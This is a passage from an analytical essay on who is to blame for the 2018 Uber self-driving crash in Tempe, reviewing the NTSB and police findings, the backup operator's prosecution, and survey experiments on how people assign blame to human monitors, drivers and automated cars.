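Green is right about the officer's position, but 350 feet is a poor replacement. The radar first detected Herzberg at that distance, and the NTSB says only that a driver would have had a clear line of sight from there, not that she was too dark to see from further away. By Green's own calculation, the car was about 320 feet away when Herzberg reached the spot where the officer had stood, and the test driver had seen the officer from twice as far. Because the 350 feet is not a measure of how far people can see at night, it should not be reduced to allow for the limits of night vision.

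His point about how pedestrians come into view is harder to dismiss. Someone walking at a steady pace on a collision course with a car barely moves across the driver's field of view until just before impact. Her image is also small until the last half to three-quarters of a second, when it suddenly grows. This effect could have delayed even a fresh driver who was looking at the road. The NTSB does not take it into account, basing its finding on the line of sight, the street lighting and where drivers usually look.

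### A driver's standard and a supervisor's

Green's main objection is that both investigations asked what an attentive driver would have done, although Vasquez was not driving. In *Death By Uber 3*, he argues that supervising automation naturally makes people less vigilant and slower to respond, so it is wrong to hold them to a driver's standards when the automation fails. This is the same disagreement as whether to judge a monitor against a fresh observer or against someone who has been on watch for a long time, and the monitoring experiments partly support him.

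Green goes further in *Death By Uber 4* and concludes that very few supervisors of a highly reliable car would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been looking at the road. He says Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome".

In the Volvo test-track experiments, 72 per cent of supervisors avoided the obstacle when the car did not brake, which does not support "very few". That obstacle was stationary and directly in front of them, whereas Herzberg was approaching from the side in the dark. A supervisor in Tempe would probably have done worse, but how much worse is unknown.

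To show that looking away made no difference, Green would also have to show that a watching supervisor would not have slowed the car enough to change the outcome. In Volvo's simulations, braking 1.4 seconds before impact was usually enough for Herzberg to get past. If a supervisor had braked then, after the car had failed to respond for more than two seconds on the straight road, Herzberg might well have lived.

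Green also classifies the car as Level 3 and says that Vasquez therefore had reason to expect a warning. The NTSB says that Uber intended the car to reach Level 4, and that the company's procedures required operators to monitor the road throughout, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Those procedures did not allow Vasquez to wait for an alarm.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that the system was disengaging, and she took over within three seconds. An alert like that may lead an operator to expect warnings about other kinds of problems too, whatever the procedures require.

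Green's claim that a pedestrian was very unlikely to be there is weaker. Uber trained its operators with dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

The evidence favours the NTSB for an alert driver who was watching the road, but is inconclusive for a supervisor who had been watching for 39 minutes. It does not show that the failure was practically undetectable, because Green relies on several assumptions that make Herzberg harder to notice than the tests suggest.

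### The phone

The NTSB calculated that Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking away from the road and towards the bottom of the centre console. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest look, at 26.5 seconds, came on her first lap, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

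The backup driver's phone was streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show, throughout the trip. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Driver May Have Been Watching TV Before Fatal Collision* (2018) reports that police found her eyes were off the road for about 7 of the last 22 minutes. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) adds that she glanced at the same spot more than 200 times in that period. Together, these figures imply an average of about two seconds per glance.

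Vasquez disputes that she was watching the programme. According to Green's *Death By Uber 1*, she said she was only listening to it and was looking at a different phone with Slack, the messaging app Uber used to communicate with operators. If so, she was doing a task her employer had given her.

This differs from what she told the NTSB in an interview. She said that her personal phone was in her bag, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events. The tablet's records show that she did not touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video shows her taking a phone out of a backpack before the trip and putting it at the bottom of the console.

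Her changing account makes the later version less credible, but the evidence against it is indirect. The camera recorded where she was looking but not the phone's screen. The Hulu records show that the programme was playing, but not whether she was watching or just listening. Two-second glances fit either explanation. Records of when messages arrived on her work phone might help, but the NTSB does not discuss any.

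Green considers the dispute beside the point because he thinks the important question is why Vasquez felt comfortable looking away at all. Whether she was watching television or reading work messages makes little difference to causation, since she would have noticed a pedestrian no sooner in either case, but it makes a large difference to blame. If she was watching television, she had chosen to stop doing her job, and she had broken a company rule she learned in training and a state law against watching a screen while driving. If she was reading work messages, much of the fault would lie with the company for expecting one person to read messages and watch the road.

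### From two operators to one

When Vasquez started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other used a laptop to check the car's planned path and record anything unusual. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made recording easier and single operators allowed it to put more cars on the road. Vasquez had begun as the person with the laptop and switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

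The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second operator might also have seen Herzberg. Streaming television would have been much harder with a colleague in the passenger seat, and the NTSB touches on this when it describes the second operator as a reminder of the first one's responsibilities.

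Uber could also have checked on its operators through the driver-facing camera in every car, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only because somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

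The more common phone use was among operators, the more Vasquez's conduct would look like a predictable result of the job rather than a personal failing. The 18 cases don't show how common it was. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and it checked so few of them that the true number of phone users could be far higher.

Green, drawing on a 2022 *Wired* article by Lauren Smiley, writes that at least one Uber supervisor noticed that cars with one occupant often came back damaged and asked for the second operator to return. The crash happened a few days later. When testing resumed that December, Uber had put two people back in each car, limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

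### Complacency and the probable cause

The NTSB is sympathetic in explaining why Vasquez looked away. It cites research on how poorly people monitor reliable automation and calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Yet it says the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

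Green regards this as a contradiction. He argues that if almost anyone in Vasquez's position would have stopped paying attention, the cause is whatever put her in that position. He suspects that the NTSB follows an old habit among accident investigators, who call the last event before a crash its probable cause and earlier events contributing factors. He cites Holden, who found that the NTSB had named a human cause in 26 of 27 accidents.

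There is strictly no contradiction, because a lapse can be typical and still be the decisive cause of a crash. However, the experiments on complacency do not show that streaming a television programme is typical. The people who neglected a gauge in the simulated cockpit were busy with other assigned tasks. The NTSB also cites Moray and Inagaki in support of its account, although they were objecting to talk of complacency. Their objection would not help Vasquez much, since looking away from a road at night for 26 seconds would not fit any sensible monitoring schedule.

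Green's objection to how the NTSB ranks the causes is stronger. The NTSB lists the software's failure to recognise Herzberg neither as the probable cause nor as a contributing factor. It seems to reason that a system under development is bound to fail, so safety depends on whatever protects the public when it does. With Volvo's braking off and no second operator in the car, Vasquez was the main protection left. But by the NTSB's own account, a person watching reliable automation is also bound to fail sometimes. The NTSB treats the software's failure as something Uber should have planned for, but it treats the human failure, which was about as predictable, as the cause of the crash.

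Its recommendations point somewhere else. All six are addressed to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. None asks operators to pay more attention. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, criticised Vasquez's phone use in a separate statement but attributed it to complacency, and he used the same word for Uber's decision to do without the second operator. (Green quotes Landsberg's remark about Vasquez as if it came from the report itself.)

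The NTSB states at the front of its report that it "does not assign fault or blame", and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. A reader could still reasonably find blame in the report, because it establishes that Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and would probably have had time to act if she had done so. These two findings correspond to obligation and capacity in the path model.

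### Police and prosecutors

The police's first public remarks were favourable to both Vasquez and Uber. Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, said the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving. According to *Unpacking the Autonomous Uber Fatality as Details Emerge* (The Truth About Cars, 2018), Moir said the operator had described the crash as "like a flash" and that the operator's first warning was the sound of the impact. The article also said the police seemed ready to clear Uber.

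On 21 March the police released video from inside and outside the car. The outside footage shows a very dark road, with Herzberg appearing about two seconds before impact, which seems to support Moir. The inside footage shows Vasquez looking down. Streetsblog USA's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* (2018) drew attention to how long she had looked away, and public criticism shifted towards her.

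The outside video made the road look darker than it was, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how much an attentive operator could see. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the recording. Phoenix New Times filmed there about a week after the crash and also recorded more light. It reported that outside experts had examined Uber's video and could not explain why it was so underexposed.

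By June the police had reversed their position. Their report of about 300 pages concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road. AZ Bike Law's *Report Uber Driver Streaming Hulu Prior to Deadly Self-Driving Crash in Tempe* quotes a news summary of the report that describes the crash as "entirely avoidable". The new evidence since March was a sight-distance test, which was relevant to whether she could have avoided Herzberg, and the Hulu records, which showed only how she had been spending her time.

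Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so the Yavapai County Attorney reviewed the case instead. In March 2019 she announced, without giving detailed reasons, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so Green's statement that the company escaped all liability is true only of criminal liability.

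The case against Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, which charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She was the only one of the people and organisations criticised by the NTSB to face a criminal charge. Her case is a clear example of what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the human in an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails.

In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence. A person is criminally negligent if she fails to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failure is a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take in the situation, so an ordinary lapse is not enough.

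Whether the operator's conduct was a gross deviation depends largely on how a jury understands "the situation". If it means driving at night on a city street, looking at a phone for a third of the journey is a gross deviation by almost any standard. But a juror who takes it to mean sitting alone in a car that has driven the same loop dozens of times without hitting anyone might expect a reasonable person's attention to wander. Even that juror might not excuse the phone use, which Uber had prohibited because operators had to be ready for the car to fail.

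The prosecution would also have had to prove causation, meaning that Herzberg would not have died but for Vasquez's conduct. Green's argument could have helped the defence here even if it is probably wrong. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The defence would have needed only to raise a reasonable doubt about whether looking away made a difference.

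Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, so no jury decided these questions. A Maricopa County judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, with no prison term.

In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness requires that the person knew about the risk and disregarded it, so Vasquez formally admitted to a worse state of mind than the original charge of negligent homicide required. But endangerment does not require that anyone died, or that looking away made any difference to whether Herzberg lived. Plea bargains reflect what each side is prepared to risk at trial, so this one is weak evidence of what Vasquez was thinking. The plea let the court punish her for not watching the road without deciding whether she would have stopped in time if she had been watching.

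## The Delft experiment on drivers who had lost the ability to intervene

Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide how much her 39 minutes of supervising the car should count in her favour. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology put a simpler version of that question to the public in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022). They described a crash in which a driver failed to take over from her car, then asked people how able she had been to take over and how responsible she was. People thought a distracted driver was far less able to intervene than an attentive one, yet held her somewhat more responsible.

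### Five versions of one crash

The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five scenarios. Twelve failed questions that checked whether they had read carefully. The remaining 238 had a median age of 25.

In every scenario, a car called Robocar has driven itself without trouble for a long time while its driver, Robyn, supervises. It then meets a situation it does not recognise and asks her to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes. Only her behaviour beforehand varies:

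- She stays focused and pays full attention to the car and the road.
- She looks for a new podcast on the car's entertainment system and stops paying attention for a few seconds.
- Her mind wanders to what she might have for dinner, also for a few seconds.
- She reads news articles on the entertainment system for a few minutes.
- She daydreams about her holiday plans.

The researchers intended the holiday daydream to last for minutes, like the news reading, but in the published wording it lasts "a few seconds". If participants saw that wording, the short and long daydreams differed only in how completely Robyn's mind had wandered.

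Participants rated how aware Robyn would be of the situation and whether she could take control and deal with it successfully, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident, each on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

Robyn's car alerted her when it needed her to intervene, a warning that many real supervisors don't get. The participants were therefore judging someone who responded too late to an alert, which is probably easier to condemn than failing to notice a fault that triggers no alert.

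### Ability fell and responsibility rose

Distraction lowered awareness by about 46 points. Beckers and colleagues report their results as regression coefficients, and the coefficient for this effect is −30.9. They coded the attentive driver as −1 and the distracted drivers as +½, so the two groups are 1.5 units apart and the fall is 1.5 times the coefficient.

Their published equations give these average scores for Robyn:

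| | Attentive | Briefly distracted | Distracted for longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 81 | 38 | 31 |
| Ability to take control | 75 | 45 | 37 |
| Responsibility | 73 | 82 | 90 |

Participants understood that distraction makes a driver less able to respond. For every 10 points lower they rated Robyn's awareness, they rated her ability to take control about 4.5 points lower. Distraction also lowered their ratings of her ability even when they rated her equally aware.

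The coefficient for the effect of distraction on responsibility is 10.2, which means a rise of about 15 points when rated awareness and ability are held constant. Its 99 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 21.50, or a rise of between half a point and 32 points, so it barely excludes zero. The data do not establish that longer distraction made Robyn more responsible than brief distraction, although the averages were higher for longer distraction.

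Participants' ratings of Robyn's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held her. The coefficient is 0.07, so participants who rated her ability 10 points lower held her only 0.7 points less responsible on average.

Participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than Robyn, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They did not hold either detectably more responsible when Robyn was distracted or when they thought she was less able to act. But the car behaved identically in all five scenarios, and it did what a partially automated car is supposed to do when it cannot handle a situation. Participants had no new reason to blame the manufacturer for Robyn's distraction unless they already believed that supervising such a car makes people inattentive.

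### The attentive driver

The case of the attentive Robyn comes closest to a miss of kind (a), one that nobody could have avoided. She did what the car's manual would require and still crashed. Participants rated her responsibility at 73 out of 100, so they showed her little leniency for paying full attention.

However, they thought the crash was avoidable, and rated her ability to deal with it at 75. Although a rating is not a probability, that is not an absurd estimate, since 72 per cent of the Volvo drivers avoided the obstacle on the test track without any request from the car. The scenario leaves out how many seconds Robyn had and why she failed. Her task would seem easy to a participant who imagined she had ten seconds and impossible to one who imagined a single second.

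The words "cannot reasonably avoid" in the article's title therefore express the researchers' view, which is based on research into how people supervise automation. Participants were not told that the crash was unavoidable, and on average they did not believe it was. To find out how people judge an unavoidable crash, researchers could keep Robyn attentive and vary the time she has to intervene, giving her one second in one version and ten in another. Beckers and colleagues varied her attention instead, so their experiment is mainly evidence about misses of kinds (b) and (c).

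### Whether responsibility should exceed ability

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues say in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012) that a person's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the system. Beckers and colleagues judge their participants' ratings by this principle. On a graph of responsibility against ability, they draw a diagonal line where the two ratings are equal. Above the line, participants hold the driver more responsible than her ability warrants, a mismatch Beckers and colleagues call a "culpability gap".

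By this standard, participants treated the attentive Robyn about right, with 73 for responsibility and 75 for ability. They held the distracted drivers far more responsible than the standard supports, with averages of 86 for responsibility and 41 for ability. The published graph shows only the distracted drivers, so it omits the one driver whose ratings roughly meet the standard.

The exact distances from the line mean little, because 41 on a scale of ability may not match 41 on a scale of responsibility. Beckers and colleagues describe the line as qualitative. Their argument rests on the direction of the ratings, because participants should have assigned less responsibility to drivers who were less able to intervene, but they assigned more.

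The principle began as design guidance, in work by Flemisch and colleagues on how to divide ability, authority and responsibility between people and machines. Not making someone responsible for a task she cannot perform is sensible advice for designers. The principle is harder to apply to judgements after a crash, because the answer depends on when her ability is measured.

Suppose the commuter could respond to almost any request from her car when she starts reading the news on its screen. Three minutes later she has little idea what is around her, and her ability to take over has dropped to 30 out of 100. If her ability at the time of the request limits her responsibility, she can be at most 30 per cent responsible, and reading for longer would make her even less responsible. By the same reasoning, a drunk driver would become less responsible with every drink. Most people reject that conclusion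 because the driver could have stayed sober, and the commuter could likewise have chosen not to read the news.

Participants who held the news reader highly responsible therefore made no obvious mistake. The principle applies more plausibly to the daydreamer, who never decided to stop supervising and whose mind may have wandered because supervising was so dull. Yet participants held both drivers about equally responsible.

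### Screens and daydreams

Beckers and colleagues cited earlier research suggesting that people would blame a driver more for choosing a distraction than for drifting into one. In their experiment, the coefficient for this difference was −4.4, with a 99 per cent interval from −10.3 to 1.9, which is compatible with either no difference or a modest one. Participants also gave similar reasons for their ratings in both cases, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may not have properly registered whether the distraction was intentional.

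Another explanation is that participants thought Robyn could have stopped daydreaming. Murray, Krasich and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*. They had 104 people read about Randy, who drives past a shop where he had promised to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake. In one version, his mind is wandering pleasantly and he could easily refocus. In the other, he is worrying about the same things and cannot easily stop. Participants rated how much his wife should blame him at 5.66 out of 7 in the first version and 4.45 in the second.

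Randy's lapse was unintentional both times, but people blamed him less when his thoughts were hard to control. Robyn's thoughts about dinner and holidays resemble the pleasant version, which Murray and colleagues wrote to suggest a high degree of control. If the Delft participants saw her daydreaming that way, they had little reason to judge it more leniently than listening to a podcast. We can't tell from their ratings how they would have judged a driver who struggled to stay alert and failed.

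A forgotten cake is very different from a car crash, and Randy was not supervising any automation. Still, the contrast suggests that people may care less about whether a monitor chose to look away than about whether she could have brought her attention back. The second question is much harder to answer when the monitor has been on watch for a long time.

### What participants wrote

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. Two people sorted the 238 comments by argument without knowing the writers' ratings.

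Most of the arguments concerned Robyn's duties. She was supposed to supervise the car and not get distracted. She had chosen to buy or drive a partially automated car and so had accepted the duties that came with it. The manual would have told her what she had to do. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people blame such drivers because they should foresee that the automation might fail.

In the path model of blame, these are mostly arguments about obligation. The few people who wrote about capacity, mentioning how easily humans get distracted or how slowly they react, gave Robyn less responsibility. Some pointed to shortcomings in the manufacturer's conduct or the car's design and shifted responsibility from her to the manufacturer. People who wrote that the car was only a machine, and so could not be to blame, tended to give less responsibility to both Robyn and the manufacturer.

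The other participants cannot simply have overlooked the driver's capacity to act, because the researchers asked everyone about it before asking about responsibility. Participants may have thought that a driver has a duty to remain able to act, so losing that ability is itself a breach of duty and does not excuse her.

### Responsibility and blame

Participants might also have been answering a different question from the one in the article's title. They were asked "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?", a wording Beckers and colleagues deliberately chose to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Someone who took it to mean "whose job was it to prevent this?" could answer "Robyn's" in all five scenarios, whether or not she was able to intervene. Malle and colleagues avoid the word "responsibility" because it is so ambiguous.

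The Randy experiment offers some evidence that the wording of the question affects people's judgments. Murray and colleagues asked about blame, fault, guilt and moral responsibility separately. When Randy's thoughts were hard to control, ratings of blame fell by 1.2 points out of 7, fault by 0.8 and guilt by 0.7, but moral responsibility by only 0.3. About 50 people read each version, so the differences between these drops could be due to chance, but they suggest that people might have judged Robyn less harshly if they had been asked about blame.

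Descriptions of the Delft result have shifted from "responsibility" to "blame". Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2021) put their data online in *Data for the study*, using a working title stating that drivers' ability to control the car "does not impact their perceived responsibility". The title of the finished article replaced responsibility with blame and added that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided the crashes. TU Delft's announcement, *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, also says that participants blamed the driver. Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, describes the rating scales themselves as measures of blame.

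### How much the null result rules out

The working title overstated the result in another way, because failing to detect an effect of ability does not prove that there was none. The 99 per cent interval for the coefficient runs from −0.07 to 0.23. Participants rated the distracted drivers about 35 points less able than the attentive one, a gap that would reduce responsibility by about 8 points if the coefficient were at the top of the interval. The data are therefore consistent with a small allowance for reduced ability, but not with one close to the 35 points that the diagonal line would require.

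To make this estimate, the researchers also had to separate two effects of distraction. It makes Robyn look careless, which should raise her responsibility, and makes her less able to act, which should lower it. The researchers did not vary her ability independently but relied on disagreement among participants in the same scenario about how able she was. Those participants may also have disagreed about other things, such as how strict drivers ought to be with themselves. A single rating is also a noisy measure of a belief, and noise tends to make a relationship look weaker than it is.

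Other experiments suggest that people sometimes take control into account. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, found that people held the human less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held a driver less responsible for a crash, and the driver's AI assistant more responsible, when the assistant was active than when it was inactive.

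In both studies, the machine had taken over part of the task. Robyn's car had the same capabilities in all five scenarios, which differed in how well she supervised it. People may excuse a driver for lacking control that the design took away from her, but not for losing control through poor supervision. This would reconcile the findings, although none of these experiments tests it directly.

Having no control does not always excuse someone. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, studied how people judge the occupants of driverless cars, who are only passengers. According to *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), research on such occupants has found that people still hold them partly responsible, in part because occupants are expected to foresee possible harm. Some Delft participants made a similar argument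 when they wrote that Robyn had chosen to use the car.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports tentative signs that drivers of partially automated cars themselves feel less responsible when they have only subtle corrections to make. It cites the Delft experiment as evidence that observers "might wrongly blame" such drivers, which is a more cautious claim than the experiment's title suggests.

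### Telling people about the limits of supervision

Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants that supervising automation tends to erode attention. Few participants could have learned this from experience, since 137 of the 250 recruits never drove a partially automated car and another 64 rarely did. Many may have assumed that anyone who tries can stay alert for an hour. The researchers think informing the public might help but leave open whether it would change anyone's judgement.

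Murray and colleagues give one reason to think it could. In their experiments, people who believed they had good control over their own thoughts tended to blame Randy more, and reminding people of times they had been forgetful made them judge others' negligence less harshly. Supervising a partly automated car for an afternoon might similarly make someone judge Robyn less harshly.

Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, first analysed public comments on the Uber case and found that people disagreed about the operator's inattention. Some wrote that anyone would get bored and lose vigilance while the automation was driving, and others that she could and should have stayed attentive. The researchers then based an experiment about a similar crash on this disagreement, describing the driver's error as either a passive loss of vigilance or an active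 distraction. Which description participants read had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver.

This is discouraging for anyone who expects that explaining vigilance will soften public opinion. But describing one driver's error as passive is a much weaker explanation than showing people that more than a quarter of the Volvo supervisors hit an obstacle the car failed to brake for. A jury that heard an expert explain those results and a prosecutor question them might respond differently.

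Participants judged the manufacturer more harshly than those in the Delft experiment had. They held it and an ordinary driver equally responsible, although they held a professional test driver more responsible than the manufacturer. In this crash the automated system had also malfunctioned, whereas Robyn's car had detected its limits and signalled for help. A visible error by the car may therefore reduce an ordinary driver's share of responsibility more than evidence that she could not have kept watching does.

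## Experiments in which driver and car both miss the hazard

In the Delft experiment only the driver failed, but in the Tempe crash both the software and the operator did. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, et al., 2020) examines how people divide blame for such crashes. The title is accurate, but the difference in blame was small in the study's most representative sample, and the human in its story had not overlooked anything.

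### Two drivers and one or two errors

Awad and Levine described cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, while the backup watches and can override the main driver. Each driver can be a human or a machine, and a human who backs up a machine is a monitor.

The crashes took two forms. In a *missed intervention*, the main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian and the backup does not override, so both have erred. In a *wrong intervention*, the main driver is on a safe course but the backup overrides and steers into a pedestrian, so only the backup has erred.

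*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the article, includes the full stories. In the monitor's story, a "robocar" is carrying a man called Hank along a mountain road. It rounds a bend, senses a man walking in its lane and detects that its brakes have failed. The other lane is empty, but the robocar stays in its lane. Participants learn that Hank could save the man by overriding the car, and that he "decided to not override".

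The first study had 786 American participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because the choice of question made no significant difference. These are the averages for missed interventions:

| Main driver | Backup | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup |
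|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human (the monitor) | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the human monitor more than the machine (73 versus 57). But they blamed a human backup just as much when the main driver was human, so the monitor did not take on any of the machine's blame. The gap between monitor and machine arose because people blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human than with another machine.

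They were not lenient towards machines in general. When a machine wrongly overrode a human, they rated the machine at 84 and the human at 19. When a human wrongly overrode a machine, they rated the human at 87 and the machine at 16.

A monitor who killed someone by intervening therefore received more blame than one who let someone die by not intervening. This gives a monitor who fears blame a reason to hesitate, although most needless interventions on real roads hurt nobody.

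### The size of the difference

Awad and Levine repeated the missed intervention in four more studies. In the second, the monitor's rating was 11 points higher than the machine's, compared with 16 in the first. In the third, the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five, and the difference was about 5 points.

The last two studies presented the crash as a newspaper report and asked only about blame. The regression results imply that 375 Mechanical Turk workers blamed the monitor about 11 points more than the machine, but that a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans blamed the monitor only about 4 points more. Both studies used the same materials, so the difference probably comes from who answered. The national sample had a median age of 49, compared with 33 for the Mechanical Turk workers, and a smaller share had degrees.

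Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too easy on manufacturers when driver and car both err, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed instead. They point to press coverage of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, when a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence for it. Because juries are drawn from the general public, the 4-point difference is a better guide than press coverage to what jurors think before a trial, but it is too small to support a strong prediction about verdicts.

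### Studies in which people blame the machine more

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In two studies, with 198 and 317 people, participants read several short stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. Some read about a human driver and others about an automated car making the same mistakes with nobody monitoring it. In both studies, people blamed the automated car more than the human driver.

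The situations also varied in difficulty. Simple ones were easy for most drivers, and complex ones had complications that demanded more skill. Novel ones, used only in the second study, called for something unusual, such as illegally crossing the centre line to pass a stationary vehicle. In that study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. This effect of difficulty was much larger than the difference between human and machine, which Franklin and colleagues admit may seem small.

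Awad and Levine's participants rated a human and a machine that had both erred in the same crash, and could compare the two, whereas Franklin and colleagues' participants judged a single driver, so the presence of a human could not reduce the blame a machine received.

Awad and Levine's second study can be used to check this explanation because it also included cars with only one driver. A human driving alone who failed to swerve received a rating of 76, and so did a fully automated car that made the same mistake. Adding a human monitor reduced the machine's rating to 60. The two articles therefore differ only on whether people blame a machine driving alone as much as a human or slightly more.

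Difficulty may account for some of that disagreement. The robocar had an easy choice because the other lane was empty. In Franklin and colleagues' second study, people clearly blamed machines more in novel and complex situations, but the result for simple ones was inconclusive. Their first study fits this explanation less well, because people blamed machines more across both simple and complex situations.

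Participants thought a mistake was more likely with a machine at the wheel, so expecting better driving from machines does not explain why they blamed them more. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that machines can meet it, but their data cannot confirm this.

Two further studies had results consistent with theirs. In Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues' *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, 2,647 people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers when they had no details of the accident. Blame also depended heavily on what the researchers call "prevention effort". *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study of human-supervised cars by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues, in which participants assigned more blame when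 the automated system caused the crash than when the human did. Here, too, only one party was at fault in each crash.

Outside driving, who gets more blame depends on who made the harmful decision. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. When the system chose the method itself, participants rated its blame at 74 and the user's at 50. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, they rated the system's blame at 47 and the user's at 87. But when the researchers swapped the roles, participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI system that had done the same thing.

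Carro and Lagnado also found that adding the system's developer to the story made the user seem like less of a cause, but did not make the AI system seem like less of one. The user in their story was not monitoring anything, but the finding suggests that how participants rate a monitor may depend partly on whether the survey mentions anyone else who could be at fault. Awad and Levine asked each participant about the human and either the car or its maker, but never both.

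### A survey based on the Tempe crash

Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), in *Plenty of blame to go around*, offered participants a longer list. They ran two studies in spring 2020, partly to learn why prosecutors had not yet charged Vasquez. The studies had 310 and 260 participants, again from Mechanical Turk.

Participants read about Kate, a test driver with good performance reviews and 10,000 miles of experience in self-driving vehicles. While looking at her phone, she fails to see a pedestrian crossing illegally away from a crosswalk, and the car kills the pedestrian. In one version, the company requires its drivers to pay attention at all times. In another, it has said that the car needs no oversight, and a third version leaves unclear whether the car needs oversight. In the fourth, Kate has turned the self-driving mode off and is driving the car herself.

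Participants rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Kate, the company and the pedestrian were, and how much they agreed that nobody was responsible. They were not asked to rate the car, so those who blamed the software could express that only through the company's rating.

| What participants read | Driver, study 1 | Company, study 1 | Driver, study 2 | Company, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving off | 74 | 40 | 65 | 34 |
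| Self-driving on, oversight required | 74 | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| Self-driving on, oversight not mentioned | 63 | 60 | 64 | 58 |
| Self-driving on, no oversight required | 61 | 64 | 50 | 57 |

Participants blamed Kate about as much when she supervised the car as when she drove it. Her blame rating was the same in both cases in the first study, and the 5-point difference in the second could easily be chance. The company's blame rating was higher when the car drove itself, by 12 points in the first study and 25 in the second.

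Awad and Levine found the same pattern. With an ordinary car, participants rated the human driver at 76 and the car or its maker at 36. With a robocar and a human monitor, the ratings were 70 and 60. In both experiments, participants held the company more responsible when the car was automated, but held the human only slightly less responsible. They seem to have judged the monitor by something close to a driver's standard, which Green argued was wrong in Vasquez's case.

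Telling participants that the car needed no oversight lowered Kate's rating by 13 points, to 61, in the first study and by 10 points, to about 50, in the second. Perhaps it did not fall further because participants thought that a test driver should watch the road whatever her employer says, or that nobody should look at a phone behind the wheel.

Other findings were less consistent. When the company required oversight, participants in the first study held Kate far more responsible than the company, but those in the second held Kate, the company and the pedestrian about equally responsible. Copp and colleagues changed several details between the studies, including the starting position of the rating slider, and could not say which result to trust.

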